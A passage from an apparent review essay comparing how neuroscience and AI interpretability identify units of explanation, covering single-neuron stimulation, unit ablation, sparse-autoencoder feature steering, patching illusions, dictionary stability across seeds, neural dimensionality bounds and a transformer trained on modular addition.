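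Stimulation had the opposite effect in the auditory cortex. Kang, Babola and Kanold (2025), in *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex*, stimulated five cells that preferred the same tone while playing that tone to awake mice. Most of the five responded more strongly. Other cells that preferred the tone responded less, even after accounting for adaptation to the repeated sound, while cells that preferred a different tone did not show this extra drop. The change persisted in the next session, without stimulation. The total response of the sound-responsive cells stayed about the same, so a later stage of the brain that merely added up the responses would have registered little change.

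Knauer and Stüttgen also saw a small average drop in firing among 630 units near a stimulated cell in anaesthetised rats. Fifty of the units changed significantly, 30 of them by slowing down, but about 32 would have changed significantly by chance. Dalgleish and colleagues found suppression in trained mice as well. It grew with the number of cells they excited, which kept the balance of activation and suppression close to its usual level.

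These results need not contradict one another. The mice in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment were sitting quietly with nothing to see, whereas Kang and colleagues stimulated cells that were already responding to a tone. Marshel and colleagues found that stimulating enough cells also activated others with similar tuning, and five cells in the auditory cortex may have been too few to do this. Nobody has yet varied the number of cells, the stimulus and the animal's training in one experiment to see which makes the difference.

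Stimulating one cell always changes the activity of others too. A behavioural effect may therefore come from the stimulated cell's spikes, from the extra firing of its neighbours or from their suppression, and experimenters cannot tell these causes apart by observing the behaviour alone.

### Sufficiency and normal use

The experiments show that a small amount of activity is enough to produce a response under particular conditions, but not whether perception uses that activity under ordinary conditions. An animal may respond when a few cells fire without normally relying on those cells, just as pressing the test button sets off a smoke alarm even though smoke triggers it differently.

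Training is the main reason for doubt. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* describes work by Amy Ni and John Maunsell, who trained monkeys to detect electrical stimulation at one place in the visual cortex. Over a few thousand trials, the weakest current the monkeys could detect fell from about 50 microamperes to 5, but they became worse at detecting faint patterns in the matching part of the visual field. When Ni and Maunsell trained them on visual patterns again, they recovered their ability to detect the patterns and became worse at detecting the current. The monkeys had evidently learned a new way of reading that patch of cortex, which interfered with the old one.

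Artificially evoked activity may also take an unusual route through the cortex. Signals from a whisker normally reach the middle layer of the barrel cortex first, then the upper layers, then the deep ones. Light or current can excite the upper or deep layers directly, so the animal may have to change the circuit it uses to detect the stimulation. Laser spots also make cells fire together at a time the experimenter chooses, which a touch on a whisker would not necessarily do.

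The MT experiments are less open to this objection because Salzman and his colleagues trained their monkeys to report the motion of dots, not the current, and the current shifted the monkeys' judgements towards the cells' preferred direction. Although the number of cells stimulated is unknown, this older work therefore gives better evidence about how the brain normally uses such cells than the experiments that counted cells most carefully. Newsome and colleagues still warn that MT may not underlie all motion perception, or even most of it, because they chose a display that suited its cells. The whisker experiment by Borst and Houweling shares the advantage of the MT work, since the rats were trying to detect a touch.

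To show that perception depends on a particular small group of neurons, an experimenter would have to silence that group during a natural task and see the animal fail. If many cells carry similar signals, silencing 14 of them might not affect its performance, even though a trained mouse can detect the stimulation of 14.

Supporters of the single-neuron view can cite the stimulation experiments as evidence for sparse coding, as Dalgleish and colleagues do, and note that a single cell's spikes, and even their timing, can alter behaviour. Supporters of the population view can reply that stimulating one cortical cell had a small effect on average, that stimulating one thalamic cell had no detectable effect, and that the more impressive results came from cells that recruited others. The pattern-completion cells would also fit Barack and Krakauer's idea of "keystone" cells.

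Barlow thought that each cell's firing means something on its own. The number of cells needed to produce a response does not show whether he was right, because a mouse that licks when any 14 cells fire need not attach a meaning to any of them. Marshel and colleagues came closer to testing this when they stimulated cells that preferred different orientations and the mice's choices followed the preferred orientation. But a group of cells that prefer the same orientation is also a pattern across a population, so both sides would have expected this result.

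## What ablating, patching and steering show in artificial networks

Unlike an experimenter stimulating a brain, a researcher can change exactly one unit of an artificial network and rerun the same input as often as needed. Researchers still don't know whether the network normally relies on that unit, or which kind of unit is worth changing.

### Removing selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the most selective units in image classifiers are also the most important. For each unit they took a, its average activity for its favourite class, and b, its average for all other classes, and calculated

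selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b).

"On the importance of single directions for generalization" (Morcos et al., 2018) compared each unit's selectivity for one class of image with its importance to the network. Selectivity was the difference between the unit's average response to its preferred class and its average response to the other classes, divided by their sum. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to cats scores 1. Importance was how much worse the network did on new images when the unit was held at zero. In a network that read handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.095. In one that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less harm than removing an unselective one.

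*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that losing one unit hardly affects average accuracy, but found the damage concentrated in particular classes. It reports that removing a unit selective for beds badly impaired recognition of bed-related scenes.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured how much individual units mattered for recognising each class in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, each of which applies one learned filter across the whole image. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

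| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers ranked the units on training images and tested them on new ones, so the result is not an accident of selection. The pattern held on average across all scenes. In a network that generates pictures, removing 20 tree units erased more than half of the tree area from pictures of churches and left the other objects intact. Switching on 20 door units added a door where a window had been, but not in the sky.

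Averaging over classes explains part of the disagreement with Morcos and colleagues. If the 365 scene classes are equally common, removing a unit could eliminate all accuracy on one class and still lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points. But averaging can't fully explain the result for the network with ten classes, where losing one class could lower overall accuracy by ten percentage points. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests redundancy as an explanation, since a useful unit can be dispensable if other units do the same work.

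A trained network may use its selective units without having needed to develop them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos tested whether networks need selectivity by penalising it during training. The networks could still do their tasks without it, and some did better. This counts against the idea that selective neurons are the natural way to solve such tasks, but Bau and colleagues' classifier still depended on the selective units it had developed.

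More recent work has not settled the matter. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found that removing units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words caused separate, specific failures of recognition. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, removed category-selective units from image networks and found that the remaining units predicted activity in the matching areas of the human brain almost as well as the full networks did. Hu and colleagues cite this result, along with Morcos and colleagues, as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for the task. However, Dipani and Ratan Murty tested how well the networks predicted brain scans, not how well they recognised images, so their result does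 not bear on that claim.

### Steering by features and by simpler directions

If dictionary features are better units than neurons, turning one up should change a model's output in the way its label suggests. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. The concepts came from the published labels of dictionary features, so each had a feature that was supposed to match it.

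Another language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. For example, an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores zero.

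The simpler methods find their steering directions in other ways. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. A linear probe uses the direction that best separates the two kinds of text. Wu and colleagues devised ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. They also tested prompting, which instructs the model to include the concept, and LoRA, which retrains the model through a small set of added weights.

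The detection column below gives the chance that a passage containing the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
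| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Dictionary features came well behind the best single direction. The table also shows, as the ablation studies did, that what a direction responds to is a poor guide to what it does. The probe detects concepts almost perfectly but steers worse than nearly every other method. Choosing the dictionary feature that best detects a concept greatly improves detection but does not improve steering.

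Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute weak steering results to the choice of features. They separate features that track the input from features that drive the output, and find that few do both. One feature in an early layer of Gemma was active on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately did nothing useful, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school". Turning up a feature in a later layer that promotes words for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. To find features that drive the output, Arad and colleagues turn each one up strongly after the neutral opening "In my experience," and check whether the words it should promote become more likely.

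They report that this filter makes steering two to three times better than in *AxBench*. Part of the gain doesn't come from the filter, since at one layer of the larger Gemma their features scored 0.293 without it, already above the 0.191 that Wu and colleagues had found. A strict filter raised that score to 0.546, but at a later layer the filter raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470. The filter also drops concepts whose features fail, so the filtered average covers an easier set of concepts than ReFT-r1 was tested on.

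Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Steering then came close to LoRA's score in *AxBench* for several forums, though it still trailed prompting. Removing Arad and colleagues' output test from the procedure made only a modest difference. Poor labels therefore probably account for some of the features' poor results, a possibility that Wu and colleagues had raised. However, prompting also improved, which suggests that the new concepts were easier.

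Side effects matter as much as strength when the aim is to find a unit with a specific effect. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made models follow instructions less well with every method, and Jørgensen and Hansen call steering by features a form of controlled damage. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to forecast this damage from a feature's ordinary activity, before any steering. The forecasts worked well in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and weakly in the smaller Gemma, but the best predictors differed between models. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activity most closely follows a behaviour are not the best ones to steer with.

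This evidence does not show that one kind of unit is best overall. Bau and colleagues' neurons had the most specific effect, and ReFT-r1's directions had the strongest effect among methods that add one direction. In both cases, the researchers had selected the units for their effect on the output. Dictionaries may still be better for discovering concepts, but researchers cannot reliably predict the effect of amplifying a feature from a label based on what activates it.

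### When later parts compensate

In the indirect-object circuit, backup heads took over when the researchers disabled the heads that normally supply the name. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind found this kind of self-repair on another task in a larger language model, even though its training had not involved randomly switching parts off. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found it in several families of models in 2024.

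Suppose the right word leads the wrong one by 4.0 in a model's scores, and one attention head directly contributes 1.5 of that lead. A researcher removes the head, but the lead falls only to 3.5 because later parts of the model now contribute 1.0 more than before. The drop of 0.5 would suggest that the head matters only a third as much as its direct contribution indicates. Rushing and Nanda found that this compensation varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the loss, which would make a useful head look harmful.

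Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup part. Before a transformer scores the next word, it rescales the residual stream to a roughly fixed length. If two parts contribute 3 and 4 at right angles, rescaling to length one turns them into 0.6 and 0.8. Removing the first part leaves only the 4, which becomes 1.0. If the score is the sum of the two, it falls from 1.4 to 1.0 instead of 0.8, so rescaling undoes a third of the damage. Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution and stop doing so when the head is removed.

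To control for repair by later parts of the network, researchers can measure the head's direct contribution while holding those parts at their original activity, then compare it with the effect of an ordinary ablation. A large difference shows that repair occurred. Removing the suspected backups together with the head shows which parts were responsible. Neuroscientists have used the same logic. In an experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, activity in a mouse's motor planning area recovered quickly after the experimenters silenced one hemisphere, but not after they silenced both.

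Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which lose their song at once when an experimenter silences a certain brain region, but recover it after a permanent lesion there. Sudden silencing disturbs other areas that normally receive input from that region. Ablating part of a trained network is more like sudden silencing, because the network gets no chance to relearn. The damage also depends on the value that replaces the missing activity. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average did more damage than fixing it at zero.

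### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching a whole head or neuron at least gives that part a value it takes on some input, but patching one direction among many units can put the network in a state that no input produces. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 how this can mislead researchers.

Suppose a layer has three units. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so unit 1 does not affect it. An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. A researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activity from the run on 5.

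| What the researcher patches | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2, both in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works perfectly although neither unit carries the input to the output. The two runs differ by 4 in unit 1 and not at all in unit 2, so their difference along that direction is 2 in each unit. The patch therefore raises unit 2 to 2, a value it never otherwise has, and activates a normally dormant pathway. Someone who searched for the direction with the largest effect could easily pick this one and report that it stores the input.

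Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Two controls follow from the table. A direction is suspect if patching it has a large effect but patching all the units it runs through has none. The researcher can also delete the part of the direction that nothing downstream reads and patch again. A genuine direction would keep its effect, but in the table's example this leaves only unit 2, and the effect disappears.

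Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected in 2024 that sensible explanations can also fail such tests, and that the illusions found in practice came largely from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network still shows that the problem can occur, but how often it occurs in real models is disputed. Explanations based on population directions are the most vulnerable to it, because a layer with thousands of units has far more directions to search than units.

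### Where a fact is found and where an edit works

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of patching called causal tracing to find where GPT models store facts. They added random noise to the name of a subject, such as the Space Needle, so that the model no longer gave the right city. Then they restored the original activity at one layer and one word at a time. Restoring blocks of neurons in the middle layers at the last word of the name did most to bring back the right answer, so they edited the weights there, and the model gave a new answer.

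Peter Hase and colleagues tested in 2023 whether the tracing showed where best to edit. If it did, edits to a fact should work best in the layers where restoring activity helped most for that fact. They found practically no relationship. Edits often succeeded in layers where restoring activity had helped little, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing had some predictive value, but still much less than the choice of layer.

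A weight change in an early layer can write a new city into the residual stream, and later layers will read it regardless of which layer normally supplies the city. An edit can therefore work in a layer that doesn't normally supply the fact. Makelov and colleagues suggest that such edits can also work through dormant pathways. The Transmitter's essay on neuroscience and machine learning raises the same problem for brain research, where experimenters who change a behaviour by stimulating an area usually conclude that the area is responsible for it.

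The control is to make the same edit at sites that the localisation method rates as unimportant. If the edit works equally well there, its success at the chosen site is no evidence that the fact was stored at that site. To support a claim about storage, researchers also have to show that damaging the chosen site removes the fact while leaving others intact, and that damaging comparable sites does not have the same effect.

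### Lesions in a microprocessor

In the experiments described so far, researchers could check one intervention against another but had no full explanation of the network to compare with their results. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did have such an explanation for the system they studied in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in early Apple computers and a close relative of the one in the Atari games console. Engineers know what each of the 6502's 3,510 transistors does. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

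Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game when removed. By the usual reasoning of a lesion study, a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong would count as a Donkey Kong transistor.

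No transistor in the chip that Jonas and Kording lesioned is dedicated to one game. Each one helps with an elementary step, such as adding two digits or holding a value until the next tick of the clock, and the chip uses these steps for every program. A lesion can disrupt one game and no other because only that game happens to depend on the broken step during the test. Jonas and Kording could repeat their lesions exactly, and they faced neither measurement noise nor any learning that might compensate for the damage, so better experimental technique would not have prevented the mistake of assigning a transistor to a game.

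The choice of behaviours contributed to the mistake. A game consists of thousands of instructions, and a lesion study that tested single instructions, such as adding two numbers, would have come much closer to the truth. But choosing those tests requires knowing that the chip works by instructions, which is a large part of what the study is meant to discover. A neuroscientist who tests whether a monkey recognises faces, or a researcher who tests whether GPT-2 finds the right name, may also have chosen a behaviour that does not correspond to any one operation in the system.

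## Whether the parts found depend on the method

Jonas and Kording at least knew what the parts of their chip were, and anyone else who examined it would count the same transistors. But the features of a sparse autoencoder depend partly on the analyst's choices and on the random numbers from which training starts. A unit of explanation should belong to the system rather than the analysis, so researchers can test a proposed unit by changing the analysis, leaving the system alone, and checking whether they still find it.

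### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that features split as dictionaries grow. One feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, became three features in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting would do little harm if larger dictionaries only described the same things in finer detail.

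Leask and colleagues tested whether small dictionaries are complete and found that they are not. They compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. The error fell if a feature added information, and rose if the smaller dictionary already held that information, because the sum then counted it twice. Features whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary mostly reduced the error. The dictionary of 1,536 features had 657 of these when compared with the dictionary of 768. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary reconstructed the activations noticeably worse wherever that phrase appeared.

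Larger dictionaries have the opposite fault. The sparsity penalty can favour one feature for a combination over separate features for its parts, and a larger dictionary has room for more combinations. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features uses two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. A dictionary of nine can give every combination its own feature, so it uses only one.

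Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler ones. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time. However, the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, and they may depend on the second autoencoder's own size and sparsity setting. The result shows that the Einstein direction has parts, but later layers of GPT-2 might still use it as a whole.

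Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is sensible advice for using dictionaries as tools, but it means giving up the claim that any one dictionary lists the network's own units.

### The same dictionary trained twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's initial weights. They trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 features on the same activations, in the same order, from Pythia 160M, a small language model. Because the features have no natural order, they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, maximizing the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both gave the same pairing, with a cosine similarity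 of at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly loose, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but it is far above the cosine of about 0.04 typical of two random directions in 768 dimensions.

Two dictionaries trained from different random seeds shared only 42 per cent of their features. Among nine such dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Many unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, so an interpretable feature can be missing from another dictionary.

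Earlier results had suggested that the seed matters less. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs gave similar results with two different seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that such studies used smaller dictionaries and a penalty on the sum of the features' activities. They found more overlap between seeds with that penalty than with TopK, a design that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. Overlap also increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

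### Unstable features in a stable subspace

If a feature in one dictionary is missing from another, the second dictionary may have failed to capture something, or it may describe the same thing differently. Suppose a network uses a whole plane of its activation space. One dictionary might cover the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. Either can reach any point in the plane by adding nonnegative multiples of two of its directions. But each direction in one dictionary is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other, a cosine of 0.5, so by the usual standard the dictionaries share no features, even though they describe the same plane. The circles that Engels and colleagues found for days and months lie in planes of this kind.

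Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a matching feature, meaning one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average feature recurred in about three-quarters of them. About 52 per cent recurred nearly every time, and about 10 per cent almost never did. With ten times as much training data, about 8 per cent still almost never recurred.

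Removing stable features did much more damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were also active on fewer tokens, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words or punctuation. But the main directions among the unstable features of one dictionary also described those of another dictionary well, so the unstable features were not random noise. In an artificial dataset with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a single plane, the ordinary features recurred almost every time and the other 20 only about a quarter of the time, as the example of the plane would suggest.

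However, the shared subspace is a weak substitute for a list of features. Its effective size was more than 450 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 60 per cent, so a random direction would have, on average, about 60 per cent of its squared length inside it. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that different descriptions of one subspace may not explain every unstable feature.

Their most useful control was a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost all the stable features disappeared in that model, but the automated interpretability scores stayed high, as Heap and colleagues would have expected.

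### Making dictionaries more stable

Other ways of enforcing sparsity make features recur more often but usually worsen reconstruction. The table compares some of the dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained. Features that "rarely recur" appear in at most 5 per cent of the other dictionaries, and those that "nearly always recur" appear in at least 95 per cent.

| Method | Active features per token | Variation reconstructed | Rarely recur | Nearly always recur |
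|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK, fewer active | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| One dictionary trained for several sparsity levels | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| Penalty on the sum of activities | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |

They also pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the features most likely to recur and briefly retrained the result. The new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. This is more informative than its stability, which is to be expected because they chose features that recur. Retraining made some features less likely to recur, which suggests that the less stable directions are of some use. The method requires training several dictionaries to obtain one. Other researchers have tried tying the directions to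 data points, ordering the features so that the first few must account for most of the reconstruction, and training on text that the model wrote.

None of these remedies guarantees that the stable features are the right ones. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies of GPT-2, including that of Leask and colleagues, found that more than 90 per cent of features recurred across seeds. But Leask and colleagues also found that features in their larger dictionaries were often combinations of simpler ones. If a training penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", it will do so in every run, so changing only the seed will not reveal the mistake.

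### How many dimensions a task allows

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they report that a population's activity is low-dimensional. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, asked whether the low dimensionality comes from the brain or from the experiment. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, developed the argument and tested it on two monkeys reaching to eight targets.

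They counted dimensions by squaring the sum of the variances along the activity's principal components, then dividing by the sum of the squared variances. Three equal variances give 9/3 = 3 dimensions, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5.

A reach lasted about 600 milliseconds. In one monkey, the population's activity needed about 126 milliseconds to change appreciably, so during one reach it could pass through only a few clearly different states. The same applies to direction. Activity stayed similar for reaches up to about 1.82 radians (104 degrees) apart, and a full circle is only 6.28 radians. With T for the length of the reach, τ for the time scale and Δ for the angular scale, Gao and colleagues proved that trial-averaged activity from M neurons has a dimensionality D of at most

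D ≤ min(M, NTC), where NTC = (2/π) × (T/τ) × (2π/Δ) = 4T/(τΔ).

Neural task complexity (NTC) sets an upper bound on dimensionality. For the first monkey it is 4 × 600 / (126 × 1.82), or about 10.5, and the 109 recorded neurons had a dimensionality of 7.1. For the other monkey the bound was 8.6, and the 42 recorded neurons had a dimensionality of 4.6. Recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in the motor cortex would not raise the dimensionality above the bound in either monkey, provided that the unrecorded neurons vary as smoothly as the recorded ones. Discarding up to two-thirds of the first monkey's neurons hardly changed the measured dimensionality, while analysing shorter stretches of the reach lowered it.

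A dimensionality far below the number of neurons is therefore poor evidence that a circuit restricts its activity. Gao and colleagues would infer such a restriction only if the dimensionality were also far below the NTC. They argue that the motor cortex is about as high-dimensional as the task and the smoothness of its activity permit, though the measured values, at 68 and 53 per cent of the bounds, leave some room for a further restriction. The bound also depends partly on the neurons, since τ and Δ come from them. Ganguli makes a similar point in the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, saying that dimensionality depends on the task's complexity and on how the brain encodes it. A richer set of conditions, such as Stringer's 2,800 natural images, can raise the dimensionality considerably.

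According to the theory, a small sample of neurons can give the right shape when activity is spread across the neurons in no particular arrangement, because the number needed then grows only with the logarithm of the NTC. If a few cells carry most of the activity, the result depends on which neurons are recorded. For example, if only one neuron in a circuit of three changes its rate, an experimenter who records the other two sees no trajectory. Barack and Krakauer's claim that trajectories look the same whichever neurons one samples therefore depends on the neurons not marking special axes, which is disputed.

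### Flat and curved dimensions

Even with a fixed task and unlimited data, the number of dimensions found depends on the method. Principal components analysis fits flat shapes such as lines and planes, but neural activity often lies on a curved one. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, calculated how much difference this makes.

Suppose eight neurons encode which of eight directions an animal is facing, and each fires only for its own direction. One number, the angle, specifies the state, but principal components analysis finds seven equally important dimensions, because the eight activity patterns are all equally far apart. It takes six of those dimensions to account for 80 per cent of the variation. If the neurons instead had the broad cosine tuning of the motor cortex cells described earlier, the patterns would lie on a flat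 circle and two dimensions would be enough, though the angle would still specify the state.

De and Chaudhuri proved that, for bell-shaped tuning curves, the number of flat dimensions needed to capture a fixed share of the variation grows as one over the width of the curves, so halving the width roughly doubles the number. The number also grows at least exponentially with the number of variables. In the example, giving every combination of three such variables its own neuron would take 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 neurons, and their activity would have 511 flat dimensions, though three numbers would describe it. Recording more data does not correct this, because the result does not depend on noise or a shortage of data.

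The bound for the reaching task also counts linear dimensions, so it can reach 10.5 even though the task varies only in time and direction. A simple task limits the count, while narrow tuning raises it above the number of task variables.

Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, compares the situation to an origami crane, a two-dimensional sheet folded into a three-dimensional shape. His example from the brain is a recording of hundreds of grid cells in rats. Their activity spanned about six flat dimensions, but within these it lay on a torus, the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut. Perich regards both numbers as correct. The two dimensions describe where the rat is. The six matter to a downstream neuron that takes a weighted sum of its inputs. Such a neuron can use only the flat dimensions, as Rigotti and colleagues showed for mixed selectivity. Six is an overestimate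 only if the aim is to count variables.

### What would count as stability

A neuron's boundaries do not depend on the analyst. Experimenters do confuse neighbouring cells, but better electrodes would reduce those errors. In contrast, no instrument could settle whether "blue square" is one feature of GPT-2 or two. Directions and manifolds are often easier to interpret than neurons, which may have no simple meaning, but they depend partly on the analyst's choices.

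Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same when the implementation changes, and explaining the system at that level. For a dictionary, this would mean keeping a feature, or a small group of features that share a plane, only if it recurs across seeds, dictionary sizes and kinds of sparsity, and does so far more often than in a random network. Steering with it should also have the same effect whichever dictionary it came from. A feature that recurs across seeds but splits when the dictionary grows would fail this test, but a plane could pass even if each run described it with different directions.

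For a brain, two random halves of the recorded neurons should give the same manifold, and its shape should survive a change of task. The experiments with brain-computer interfaces add a test that does not depend on counting dimensions, since the monkeys had a reason to leave the manifold and could not do so quickly. The bound could be used for another test. Suppose the monkey whose activity had a dimensionality of 7.1 also had to reach at many speeds, over a range three times the change in speed needed to alter the activity appreciably. If the constant in the formula applies to speed as it does to time and angle, the bound would rise from 10.5 to about 25. A dimensionality that stayed near 7 would be evidence that the circuit itself limits the activity. If it rose to about 17, the same share of the new bound, the simplicity of the original task would be the better explanation.

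## One computation described four ways

Researchers can test a description by checking whether it still holds when they use a different method. They can also compare different kinds of description of the same network, if the network is simple enough for each description to be nearly complete. The best-studied case is a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113.

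### A network that adds modulo 113

In addition modulo 113, numbers wrap around at 113 as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 21 gives 121 − 113 = 8. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised these within about 1,400 passes through the data but did badly on the rest until around the 10,000th pass, when it quickly learned to answer nearly all of them. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

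Nanda and colleagues found that the network gives each possible answer c a score close to

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Each α is a fitted weight, and each k is a frequency, the number of cycles the cosine completes as c runs through all 113 values. For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. The table shows the cosines for 100 + 21 and their sum with every weight set to 1.

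| Frequency | Answer 8 (right) | Answer 0 | Answer 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Frequency 14 alone gives 8 nearly the same score as 0 or 105, but the other frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. When the frequencies are weighted equally, no wrong answer to any sum scores more than 2.6. The formula explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing those scores with the formula's lowers the loss, which was already tiny.

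### Neurons, features, circuit and circles

The neurons have periodic tuning. As a increases with b fixed, a typical neuron's activity rises and falls at regular intervals. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity. One neuron has frequency 42, so its tuning curve has many narrow peaks. Reordering the values of a in steps of 35, wrapping around at 113 (0, 35, 70, 105, 27 and so on), merges the peaks into one smooth hill, because 42 × 35 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 113.

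This description predicts a neuron's activity for any sum, including sums the network never saw in training. It suggests replacing neurons with their formulas, and when Nanda and colleagues did this for the 433 neurons with good formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent. But the other 79 neurons have no good formula, and a list of tuning curves does not explain how the neurons jointly produce an answer.

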